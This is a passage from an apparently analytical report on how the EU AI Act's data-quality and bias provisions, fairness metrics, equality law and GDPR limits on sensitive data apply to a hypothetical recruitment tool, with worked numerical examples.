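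Later audits found similar or worse problems in tests for language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) used an expert review of 5,700 questions to estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contained an error. Among the virology questions reviewed, 57% did. The errors counted included wrong answer keys, unclear questions and questions with several right answers. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse found published evidence that contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists had written to be extremely difficult.

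These were public tests that experts had reason to scrutinise. Nobody can infer the error rate of a private recruitment dataset from them, but they make a claim of zero errors hard to believe. The virology result also shows that a dataset with an acceptable average can contain a very poor subset.

ETSI's check of the labels in the census data covered only the 153 people, out of 32,561, who had capital gains above $50,000. The dataset listed them all as earning more than $50,000, which gave a much better score of 100%. But these were the easiest labels to get right, and the score is almost no evidence that the other 99.5% are correct.

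The effect of an error depends on whether it is in the training data or the testing data. A learning system can often tolerate scattered mistakes in its training data if correct examples outweigh them. In testing data, scattered mistakes distort the result directly. If 6% of the labels are wrong in a test with two possible labels, a perfect tool will appear to make errors in 6% of cases. This is an argument for stricter limits on testing data, which is also usually smaller and easier to check. Systematic mistakes are dangerous in both, because a tool can learn them as a pattern and then score well on a test that repeats them.

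### When cleaning makes data worse

A provider under pressure to reach a low error rate may delete whatever looks wrong. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, human reviewers confirmed that, on average, only 51% of the labels an algorithm had flagged as errors were wrong. Deleting every flagged label would have removed almost as many acceptable labels as bad ones, and many of the acceptable ones probably belonged to unusual or difficult cases that the system needed in its training data.

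Automatic rules can flag valid records from a whole group as errors. If the provider's software accepts only German grades, it will treat a Portuguese 16 out of 20 as impossible. Deleting the flagged records could remove nearly all 400 Portuguese applications while raising the dataset's measured accuracy.

Counting duplicates also requires care. ETSI counted 24 pairs of identical records in the census data as duplicates, but the dataset has no personal identifiers, so some pairs may describe two people who gave the same answers.

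Removing incomplete records can also change who is in the data. Suppose 10% of men's applications and 30% of women's have at least one blank field, perhaps because more women had career breaks that did not fit the form. If the provider keeps only complete applications, it is left with 12,600 from men and 4,200 from women. Completeness rises to 100%, but women's share of the applications falls from 30% to 25%.

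Filling the gaps avoids that loss but can create errors. If 2,000 applicants left "years of experience" blank because they had none, and the provider inserts the average of eight years, the data will show beginners as experienced workers. Asking the applicants would be more accurate, but many will not reply, and data protection law requires the provider to collect no more personal data than it needs. It is often better to mark the value as missing, so that the system can treat it differently from a zero.

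Testing data can also be too clean. Real applicants will still leave blanks and make typing mistakes, so a tool tested only on tidy applications may look more reliable than it is. The provider should correct the labels used to score the test, but leave some of the blanks and typing mistakes in the applications.

AISI's advice that outliers should be "justified or corrected" is safer than automatic deletion because it lets providers keep records that are unusual but correct. A standard could also require the provider to keep the original data where the law allows, log how many records each cleaning rule removes or changes, and report every group's share before and after cleaning. An assessor who saw Portugal's count fall from 400 applications to almost none would know which rule to question.

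## "Possible biases": what is measured and who sets the limit

A provider could correct every error in its data, match the target population exactly and still train its tool on unfair decisions. Article 10(2)(f) addresses this risk by requiring an examination for "possible biases". But the Act does not define bias, and neither the Act nor the 2026 amending regulation specifies how to measure it, as Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026).

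### Statistical bias, bias in standards and discrimination

Statisticians, standards bodies and lawyers mean different things by bias and related words:

- Statistical bias is a consistent numerical offset between an estimate and the true value. This definition appears in ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), the final draft of a technical specification known as TS 12791.
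- In AI standards, bias is a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups" compared with others. The wording comes from the technical report TR 24027, ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021).
- Discrimination is a legal concept. It is direct if someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex. It is indirect if an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

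"Treatment" in the standards' definition is very broad. *Algorithmic bias risk management guideline* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025), written for Estonia's justice ministry, uses nearly the same definition and counts perception, representation, prediction and decisions as treatment.

The three notions can easily give different results for the same tool. If the recruitment tool underestimated every applicant's experience by two years, it would have a statistical bias but would treat men and women alike. If it reproduced the recruiters' decisions perfectly, it would have no statistical bias relative to those decisions, but it would shortlist women half as often as men, which is a bias in the sense of TR 24027.

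Whether a difference in shortlisting rates is also discrimination depends on the reasons for it. Suppose an employer shortlists only people with a forklift licence, and far fewer women than men have one. The employer could probably justify the rule for a warehouse driver but not for an accountant, even if the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates were the same for both jobs.

Discrimination can also occur without any difference in results between the groups tested. The tool might shortlist 35% of each sex but reject one applicant because her letter mentions a pregnancy. EU law treats that rejection as direct sex discrimination, but comparing the shortlisting rates of men and women would not reveal it.

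### Unwanted by whom?

A tool that ranks applicants has to treat them differently, so a standard needs a way to separate acceptable differences from harmful ones. The ISO/IEC documents do this with the word "unwanted". *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for national equality bodies, explains that unwanted biases are those the provider or deployer did not intend as part of the system's design or purpose.

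The scope of prEN 18283 still takes this approach. It includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", according to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), which lists an English draft dated November 2026.

Mittelstadt describes a CV-screening system that has learned to associate career breaks with poor performance, which puts people who have taken parental leave at a disadvantage. Mittelstadt calls this bias unwanted, but that term leaves out the applicants. An employer might deliberately make an unbroken career a selection criterion, and the provider might build the tool accordingly. Both companies would then want the bias, and it would harm parents just as much. It is also unclear whether a bias counts as unwanted when the provider objects to it but the deployer wants it.

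The wording can reasonably be defended. The scope only "includes" unwanted bias, so the standard may cover other kinds, and it places the subject in the context of the AI Act. Article 10(2)(f) covers biases that are likely to cause harm, whatever the companies wanted. A standard limited to bias that companies did not want would therefore not cover the whole legal duty.

As Mittelstadt quotes it, TR 24027 defines a fair outcome as one that respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. Someone still has to decide which discrimination is unjust, and the established norms may be part of the problem if, for example, a company has a habit of hiring men.

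The final draft of TS 12791 gives stakeholders a limited role. An organisation must declare which stakeholders took part in decisions about the system, and they must indicate whether they are satisfied with how it works, but the organisation can choose whom to involve. The draft also lists legal requirements only as something that "can" inform its rules on bias, alongside customer expectations and internal goals.

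### How a bias standard works

CEN and CENELEC adopted TS 12791 in November 2024, according to its catalogue entry (*Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, 2024). As a technical specification, it creates no presumption of conformity, but it gives a good idea of the steps a harmonised standard could require.

| Step | Requirement in the final draft of TS 12791 | Recruitment example |
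|---|---|---|
| Identify sources | Document and evaluate possible bias from data sources, selection and labelling | Recruiters' habits, too few Portuguese applications |
| Choose groups | Consider groups at risk, even if the data do not label them | Women, Portuguese applicants, Portuguese women |
| Choose measures | Select measures and justify the choice | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's |
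| Assess | Test the data, the model and the whole system | Compare the past decisions, then the tool's |
| Treat | Assess and treat the risks, and consider adjusting the data | Ask recruiters to judge some applications again |
| Record what remains | Explain differences between groups and set criteria for repeating the tests | Explain why a gap remains after treatment |

The clauses in Davenport's outline of prEN 18283 follow a similar order. The committee circulated a working draft in March 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the trade union confederation ETUC responded by proposing more guidance on mitigating bias.

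For the first step, TR 24027 groups the sources of bias into human thinking, data and engineering decisions. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) reports that TR 24027 defines 23 types of bias. A long list makes a problem harder to overlook, but it does not show which problems matter in recruitment.

Whether a test finds bias can depend on which groups it compares. Suppose the tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups and shortlists 50 younger men, 20 older men, 20 younger women and 50 older women. Men, women, younger people and older people each have a shortlisting rate of 35%, yet the rate for older men and younger women is 20%, compared with 50% for the other two groups. Grazioso and colleagues use an existing term for this, "fairness gerrymandering". Testing every combination of characteristics would reveal it, but many combinations would contain too few people for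 a reliable estimate.

If the training data do not identify a group, the draft of TS 12791 requires the organisation to add an identifier for testing where the available data allow it. In one of its examples, a credit-rating system learns from data that exclude gender, but the provider collects gender separately to test for bias. Collecting data on ethnicity or health for this purpose is much harder because data protection law restricts it.

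A measure also has to fit the type of decision. Suppose the tool invites some applicants to interview, puts others on a reserve list and rejects the rest. It invites 35% of men and 35% of women, but puts 25% of men and 5% of women on the reserve list. A test that compared invitations with all other outcomes would find no difference, although the tool rejects 60% of women and 40% of men. Grazioso and colleagues warn against merging categories in this way and propose measures that work on all the outcomes at once.

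Under the final draft of TS 12791, the organisation must also decide what tolerances are appropriate for the correctness of the system's results. It must justify its criteria and define them before the evaluation, and criteria for outputs must be quantitative. As with limits on representativeness, a lenient provider can pass where a stricter one fails, but fixing the limit in advance prevents a provider from adjusting it after seeing the score.

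The draft European standard on risk management takes the same approach. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. Unless prEN 18283 sets limits, providers will probably choose their own.

Mittelstadt expects this outcome because standards bodies have long faced doubts about their democratic legitimacy and tend to avoid questions of value. *Standardised bias?* describes the committee's dilemma, which is that a vague standard would give providers little help, while a prescriptive one could not fit every system and society.

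Some treatments carry legal risks of their own. One, listed in TS 12791, is to use different models for different groups. In recruitment, that could mean assessing a woman by one formula and a man with the same CV by another, which may be direct discrimination. The final draft describes its techniques as independent of context, so a provider must check whether a technique is lawful before using it.

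### Four measures that cannot all be equal

To compare the tool's decisions with the recruiters' decisions, assume for now that the recruiters were always right. Four measures are then useful:

- The selection-rate ratio is the proportion of women the tool shortlists, divided by the proportion of men. A result of 1 means equal rates.
- The false positive rate is the proportion of applicants rejected by the recruiters whom the tool shortlists.
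- The false negative rate is the proportion of applicants shortlisted by the recruiters whom the tool rejects.
- Precision is the proportion of the tool's shortlist that the recruiters had also shortlisted.

TR 24027 includes most of these measures under other names. "Demographic parity" means equal selection rates, "predictive equality" means equal false positive rates, and "equality of opportunity" means equal false negative rates. "Equalized odds" requires each of these error rates to be equal across groups.

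Suppose the tool has a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 30% for both sexes. To keep the numbers simple, the table shows the tool's results on all 20,000 past applications, although a real test would use separate data.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| Shortlisted by the recruiters | 5,600 | 1,200 |
| Shortlisted by both the recruiters and the tool | 3,920 | 840 |
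| Shortlisted by the tool only | 980 | 210 |
| Total shortlisted by the tool | 4,900 | 1,050 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 11.7% | 4.4% |
| Selection rate | 35% | 17.5% |

Among applicants whom the recruiters rejected, the tool is more than twice as likely to shortlist a man as a woman. Its selection-rate ratio is only 0.5, though it looks fair on precision and false negatives.

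These differences follow from the base rate, p, which is the proportion of each group that the recruiters shortlisted. The tool correctly shortlists a fraction p × (1 − false negative rate) of all applicants in the group. At 80% precision, it adds one false positive for every four correct choices. Dividing the false positives by the fraction whom the recruiters rejected, 1 − p, gives:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

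The false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.7, or 11.7%, for men and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.7, or 4.4%, for women. Only the first fraction differs, so the difference in base rates accounts for the entire gap.

The provider could make one of the other measures equal, but only by giving something up. Keeping the results for men as they are:

| Change for women | Women shortlisted | Women's precision | Women's false positive rate | Selection-rate ratio |
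|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,050 | 80% | 4.4% | 0.5 |
| Same two error rates as men | 1,400 | 60% | 11.7% | 0.67 |
| Same selection rate as men | 2,100 | at most 57% | at least 18.8% | 1 |

In the last row, even a tool that selected all 1,200 women the recruiters shortlisted would also have to select 900 women they rejected. The provider could instead lower the men's selection rate to 17.5%, but the tool would then reject at least 56% of the men the recruiters shortlisted.

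Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied this conflict in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The developer of COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally well in both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending. In the 2017 version of the paper, precision was similar for both groups when the threshold for "high risk" was set at a score of 4 or above, but the error rates differed at every threshold.

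Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). In their version, the scores must be calibrated. For example, of the people in each group who score 70%, about 70% should turn out to be positive cases.

A narrow exception is a tool that never shortlists anyone the recruiters rejected. Its precision would be 100% and its false positive rate zero for both sexes, and its false negative rates could also be equal. But its selection rates would still differ, since even a perfect copy of the recruiters' decisions would shortlist 40% of men and 20% of women. A standard therefore cannot require equality on all four measures while the base rates differ.

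The standard could require providers to report all four measures, or require equality on one of them. Choosing which one is a judgement about whose interests matter most. Employers may care about precision, and suitable applicants about false negatives. The selection-rate ratio compares how often each group gets a chance, which is why New York City uses it in its rules on hiring tools, where it is called the "impact ratio". If the standard leaves the choice to providers, each can pick the measure that makes its tool look best.

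### When the recruiters were wrong

Three of the four measures treat the recruiters' decisions as correct. But if 40% of women were suitable, the same proportion as of men, and recruiters recognised only half of them, then the recruiters wrongly rejected 1,200 of the 2,400 suitable women.

The tool shortlists 1,050 women, including 840 whom the recruiters had chosen. Anywhere from none to all of the other 210 might be suitable, so the tool's actual false negative rate for women is between 56% and 65%, although the test measured 30%. If the recruiters judged men correctly, the measured rate of 30% for men is accurate. The tool would therefore meet a requirement for equal false negative rates while rejecting suitable women about twice as often as suitable men.

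More accurate prediction would not solve the problem, because a model that copied the recruiters' decisions perfectly would reject half of the suitable women. The selection-rate ratio of 0.5 reveals the difference, but it would be the same if the recruiters had been right. The provider needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as new judgments of a random sample by experienced recruiters who cannot see the applicants' sex or the original decisions. The applications may still contain signs of sex, and the new judges could share the original recruiters' prejudices.

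TS 12791 partly recognises the problem. The final draft warns against assuming that human labels are of high quality and requires a check for "inappropriate" imbalances among labels. There are 0.67 shortlisted men for every rejected man and 0.25 shortlisted women for every rejected woman, so the provider would at least notice the gap, but would still have to decide whether it was inappropriate. Later tests compare how correct the results are for each group, which again depends on the labels.

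*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes "data bias profiles" that cover unfair labels, missing groups, and indirect signs of a protected characteristic. These are more useful than a single bias score because adding applications from women could correct their underrepresentation without removing recruiters' prejudice from the labels. The paper also raises two unresolved questions under the Act: which biases lead to discriminatory models, and what evidence would show that a provider had made enough effort.

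### Can a measure represent EU equality law?

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) makes the best-known argument against automating this judgement. It describes the approach of European courts as "contextual equality". In each case, judges decide which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how large the disadvantage must be, what evidence counts and whether the employer has a valid justification.

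Courts generally avoid fixed statistical thresholds because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm, the group and the country's history. For example, a gap in who receives a newsletter is less serious than a gap in who gets a job. Automated tests need fixed rules, which the law omits by design. Wachter and colleagues argue that a developer who wrote such a rule into software would take over a decision that belongs to the courts.

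Wachter and colleagues still propose a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for evidence. People who lose out to an algorithm may never find out, so courts can no longer rely on victims noticing something suspicious. The statistic compares a group's share of the people accepted with its share of those rejected, among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

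In the recruitment data, women make up 18% of shortlisted applicants and 36% of rejected ones. But suppose the applications were for two types of post:

| Type of post | Men's applications | Men shortlisted | Women's applications | Women shortlisted | Shortlisting rate for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10,500 | 5,250 | 1,500 | 750 | 50% |
| Office | 3,500 | 350 | 4,500 | 450 | 10% |

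The totals are the same as before, but the disparity disappears within each type of post. Women make up 12.5% of both the shortlisted and the rejected applicants for technical posts, and 56% of both groups for office posts. The overall disparity arises because women applied more often for posts that were harder to get. This is Simpson's paradox, which TR 24027 lists among the sources of bias in data.

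If the rows instead separated people with unbroken careers from people with career breaks, the conditional disparity would again be zero, but it would hide the rule that put women at a disadvantage. Grazioso and colleagues note more generally that deciding which differences are legitimate is a value judgement, similar to the question of justification in court. Even the statistic that Wachter and colleagues proposed to take account of context therefore depends on that context.

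In one reply from supporters of fairness measures, *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained and compared prediction models with fairness constraints. They concluded that decisions made with AI can be legally fair, depending on the case and the justification. But they described their results as preliminary, and their conclusion supports the contextual approach more than it refutes it.

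*Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) argues that criteria based on these measures can help providers assess the risk of discrimination. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) considers the Act's lack of specific measures a critical gap and outlines a framework to fill it. Both proposals could make tests more consistent, but a court could still disagree with the result.

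Grazioso and colleagues offer a stronger reply. EU law defines indirect discrimination partly by the disadvantage that a rule "would" cause, so a provider can look for it before anyone suffers harm. A statistical difference does not prove discrimination, but it can be enough for a court to presume it, and the employer then has to prove otherwise.

Wachter and colleagues' objection is convincing against a standard that declares every tool with a ratio above some limit free of discrimination. It is much weaker against a standard that specifies how to calculate the evidence. Such a standard could require the ratio for all applicants, the ratio for each type of post, and a reason for every characteristic used to divide the applicants. An assessor could then question a choice to divide them by career breaks.

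### Examining, mitigating and achieving a result

The recruitment provider would meet much of its Article 10(2)(f) duty to examine its data by calculating the difference between men and women, checking the types of post and investigating how the recruiters made their decisions.

Article 10(2)(g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases identified. Mitigating a bias means reducing it, so some may remain. A provider that raised the ratio from 0.5 to 0.7 by correcting unfair labels might have complied, but its case would be weaker if it could have reached 0.9 with little more work. A standard could make most of this testable by requiring providers to report the figures before and after treatment, the alternatives they considered and their reasons for stopping, though it would still be open to dispute whether the measures were appropriate.

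Article 10 does not require equal shortlisting rates or equal error rates. Paragraph 3 does require a result, because the data must have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. One could plausibly argue that labels distorted by discrimination lack these properties, but that reading would prohibit certain faults in the data without guaranteeing equal outcomes.

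Article 15(4) of the Act uses stronger language. It requires the developer of a system that continues to learn after sale to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This could apply to the recruitment tool if it learned from its own shortlists.

Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, reads Article 10(2)(f) and (g) narrowly. The two points cover training, validation and testing data, so the usual fairness measures for a system's outputs do not apply directly. On this reading, the provider must examine the recruiters' ratio of 0.5, which it can calculate from the dataset alone. Measuring false positives, false negatives and precision requires a trained tool.

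The text supports Meding on what must be examined, but a provider can hardly judge whether biased data are "likely" to lead to discrimination without looking at what a tool does with them. Annex IV also requires the technical documentation to include measures of potentially discriminatory impacts. Testing outputs therefore seems a sensible part of the examination, even if the duty concerns the data. The scope of prEN 18283 already covers bias from an algorithm's design. Meding warns that standards have to stay within the law, so the committee may have to explain how clauses on such bias support Article 10.

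In a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) concludes that the Act regulates bias as a technical problem of product safety and leaves the legal assessment of discrimination to existing equality law. Deman also finds a gap in the Act's coverage of bias that emerges only once people use a system.

Equality law imposes a duty to reach a result. An employer may not discriminate, however carefully the provider examined its data, and direct discrimination does not require intent. If a provider fully follows a cited standard on bias, its tool is presumed to meet the parts of Article 10 that the standard covers. But if an employer using the tool shortlists women half as often as men, a rejected applicant could still rely on that figure in court, and the employer might have to justify it.

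## Testing for bias when sensitive data are restricted

The recruitment provider can compare shortlisting rates for men and women because its data include each applicant's sex. To do the same for ethnic origin, religion or disability, it needs data that it probably doesn't have and that EU law largely forbids it to process. Organisations often do not know their applicants' ethnicity, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) note in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*.

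The prohibition is in Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and covers special categories of personal data. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, counts six characteristics protected by EU equality law. Four are also special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The other two are sex and age. Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act requires providers to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the GDPR restricts their use of the obvious evidence for four of the six characteristics.

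The GDPR's restriction on sensitive data is itself partly a protection against discrimination. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes it as preventive, since an organisation cannot deliberately use a characteristic it does not know. This works better against a prejudiced recruiter than against a learning system, which can pick up proxies (features that stand in for a characteristic). In an example Van Bekkum bases on an audit of the Dutch education agency, a system uses students' type of education, age and distance to their parents' address to look for those who falsely claim to live away from home. None of these features is ethnicity itself, but the agency needs data on ethnicity to check whether they correlate with it.

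The GDPR's ban on processing special categories of personal data has exceptions. One is explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and applicants who want a job may not feel free to refuse. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* concludes that the grounds for processing such data should rarely be available in recruitment. Another exception requires a specific EU or national law. Van Bekkum knew of no national law that allowed such processing to remove bias from AI, so the AI Act had to provide that legal basis.

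### How the exception changed in 2026

The Act's original exception, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace it with a wider Article 4a. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, responded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the extension in principle, because undetected bias can harm far more people than the test puts at risk, but wanted the Commission's looser wording tightened.

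The regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 kept the wider scope and restored the stricter test:

| | Original Article 10(5) | Commission proposal | Article 4a as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Same as the proposal |
| Test for high-risk providers | "Strictly necessary" | "Necessary" | "Strictly necessary" |
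| Test for everyone else | No permission | "Necessary and proportionate" | "Strictly necessary" |

For everyone else, the adopted text also limits the permission to biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The EDPB and EDPS had asked for that limit, and for examples of non-high-risk systems that would justify the processing. A recital now gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. Legislators did not add the authorities' other proposed limit, that the risk of harm from bias in non-high-risk systems be "sufficiently serious".

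Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, although the duty to examine recruitment data for bias starts on 2 December 2027. According to the recital, providers should be able to prepare beforehand.

The GDPR requires a lawful basis for any processing of personal data, even when an exception to the ban applies. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10 obliges providers to look for bias. But that obligation does not yet apply to the recruitment provider, and Article 4a states that it does not require deployers or providers of other systems to look for bias. The EDPB and EDPS had warned that merely permitting the processing with the word "may" would cause legal uncertainty. Organisations without a legal obligation might rely on a legitimate interest instead, but people can object to such processing, and van Bekkum points out that many objections could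 make the data unrepresentative.

### Who may look for which bias

Van Bekkum reads the original exception as allowing a provider to use special-category data only to examine its training, validation and testing data, not to look for bias in the finished model or monitor the system in use. Article 4a still ties high-risk providers, but no one else, to the dataset duties in Article 10(2)(f) and (g). An employer could therefore test the recruitment tool's actual decisions for ethnic bias, while the provider that built it might be allowed to examine only the datasets. The legislators can hardly have intended this, and a provider could argue that examining data for likely discrimination includes checking what a model does with them.

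A Dutch case shows why the wider permission matters. The dating app Breeze recommended people partly based on likes from similar users, which could disadvantage members of some ethnic groups. In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, concluded that Breeze was allowed, and required, to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum observed that no exception allowed the company to process the data it needed, because dating apps are not high-risk. He also doubted that correcting the dataset would help, since the bias might come from the algorithm or from who used the app. Article 4a now covers such a company if it meets the conditions.

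### The conditions

Anyone using the exception must first show that the processing is strictly necessary. In EU case law, a measure is not necessary if a less intrusive one would also contribute effectively to the aim. Van Bekkum infers that providers must define precisely which biases they are looking for and how they will look for them, and should prefer a sample to the full dataset.

The provider can calculate how many people's sensitive data a bias test needs. If the true shortlisting rates of two ethnic groups are 40% and 30%, about 700 applicants from each group are enough to estimate the gap to within 5 percentage points, so collecting the ethnicity of all 20,000 applicants would be hard to justify. But if one group makes up only 5% of applicants, the provider would have to ask roughly 14,000 applicants for their ethnicity to find 700 members of that group. Testing for bias against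 small minorities therefore requires sensitive data about many people outside them.

Article 4a(1) adds six conditions, all of which must be met:

| Condition | Recruitment example | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Explain why invented applications would miss the bias | The reasons, but not against any fixed limit |
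| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Replace names with codes and block other uses of the ethnicity column | The system's settings |
| (c) Strict, documented access for authorised people only | Let two named analysts open the file | The access log |
| (d) No transfer to, or access by, other parties | Keep the file from employers | Contracts and transfer logs |
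| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Delete the answers after the last test | Whether the file is gone |
| (f) Records of why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Write down the reasons | Whether the record exists and is convincing |

Condition (d) limits cooperation between the employer and the provider. An employer that tests the tool might find that it rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group, but is not allowed to send the provider the applicants' ethnicity. It could presumably report each group's rejection rate, provided that nobody can identify an individual from the rates.

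Condition (e) prevents the provider from keeping a permanent test set. If the provider retrains the tool a year later, it will have to ask applicants again. The Act also does not specify how much bias may remain for it to count as "corrected".

### Why the exception is not in the standards

In June 2025 JTC 21 was not standardising the original exception, partly because it is a permission and not a requirement. Besides "strictly necessary", Davenport singled out "cannot be effectively fulfilled" as hard to standardise. It is not publicly clear whether the committee has since started to standardise the exception.

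The argument that Article 4a(1) is only a permission is not fully convincing. Nobody has to use it, but anyone who does must meet all its conditions, and the amended Article 10(1) lists it among the quality criteria for datasets. Conditions (b) to (d) concern familiar matters such as access control, for which a committee could write testable requirements. The two phrases that troubled Davenport are harder to make testable. A standard could require providers to try certain alternatives in a fixed order and record why each failed, but it would still have to define failure. For example, if synthetic data revealed a gap of 6 points where real data would reveal 10, someone would have to decide whether testing with the synthetic data was effective.

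Such a standard would also have limited effect, because a presumption of conformity with the AI Act does not bind data protection authorities when they apply the GDPR. The EDPB and EDPS stress that these authorities would be first in line to supervise processing under Article 4a, so their guidance may be more useful than a standard. According to Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines in June 2026 that would address bias detection, include concrete examples and possibly be final by the end of the year. A privacy officer at the education company Blackboard told the same conference that "the balance isn't quite right yet", even with the wider exception.

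### Ways to avoid holding the data

Under condition (a), a provider must consider alternatives before using special categories of personal data. None of the main alternatives provides a complete test for bias without using some sensitive data.

Voluntary disclosure is the simplest method, but people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and the tool shortlists 200 of them, a rate of 20%. If the provider asks afterwards, and 80% of the shortlisted but only 40% of the rejected reply, 160 of the 480 replies will come from shortlisted applicants. The rate will appear to be 33%, which may be higher than the majority's. Asking before the decision removes this distortion, though applicants who expect discrimination may still prefer not to answer. Researchers also disagree on whether people should state their own ethnicity or an organisation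 should assign it by set criteria. Van Bekkum found no established best practice.

A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, may already hold the data lawfully. Van Bekkum thinks a provider could receive anonymised data from such a body, but also thinks condition (d) rules out platforms for sharing sensitive data. It would be safer for the provider to send its decisions to the office and receive only each group's shortlisting rate. The office would need a legal basis for matching the records, and it would have to withhold results for very small groups, since a rate of zero among three applicants reveals what happened to all three.

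Encrypted computation splits the trust between two parties. Suppose each applicant answers 1 if they belong to the group and 0 if not. The applicant's device splits the answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to the answer after any multiple of 100,000 is dropped. A 1 might become 73,820 and 26,181, which add up to 100,001. The provider receives one number and an independent auditor the other. Each adds up its numbers for the shortlisted applicants, and the two totals, combined in the same way, give the number of group members on the shortlist. Neither party sees an individual answer unless they collude. Applicants must still be willing to answer truthfully, and it is uncertain how condition (d) would apply to the auditor's half. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes cryptographic audits as emerging, and *Fairness versus Privacy*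 (Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet, 2024) considers privacy-preserving alternatives understudied.

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. Van Bekkum points out that generating representative records requires a representative sample of real people, so a provider may need the exception to create the data that condition (a) requires it to prefer. Anonymised data raise a similar problem, because somebody must first collect the original information. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it opened for public feedback, may clarify how thoroughly identities must be removed.

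The provider could also change only the name on real applications and see whether the scores change. This test requires no data on applicants' ethnicity. It would detect a tool that gives lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names, but not one that does so for people from a postcode where many members of a minority live.

### Inferring group membership

Testers can also use names and postcodes to guess which group each applicant belongs to, but the GDPR's ban probably still applies when they guess ethnicity. The ban covers data that reveal special categories, such as ethnicity, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) note in *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*.

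The guesses also tend to make bias look smaller. Suppose the tool shortlists 40% of group A and 30% of group B, a true gap of 10 points. Of the applicants classed as A, 90% really belong to A, and of those classed as B, 70% really belong to B. If the mistakes are unrelated to the tool's decisions, the provider will see:

| Classed as | Calculation | Apparent shortlisting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 30% | 39% |
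| Group B | 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 30% | 33% |

The apparent gap is 6 points, because each class contains some members of the other group. In general:

apparent gap = (share of A correct + share of B correct − 1) × true gap

The multiplier here is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.6. If a standard allowed a gap of at most 8 points, the tool would fail on the true figures and pass on the inferred ones. A provider with a less accurate method, with 70% and 60% correct, would look even better because the gap would shrink to 3 points.

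The provider can reverse the effect by dividing 6 by 0.6, but this also magnifies chance errors. To estimate the true gap to within 5 points, it would need almost 2,000 applicants in each class, compared with about 700 if it knew their ethnicity. It also has to know how accurate the guesses are for its own applicants. If only 80% of the guesses in one class and 60% in the other were correct, the apparent gap would be 4 points, and dividing by 0.6 would give 6.7, well below the true gap of 10. Public statistics may not show this accuracy. Van Bekkum notes that figures on ethnicity by postcode were probably unsuitable for the education agency because they described the general population, not students with grants.

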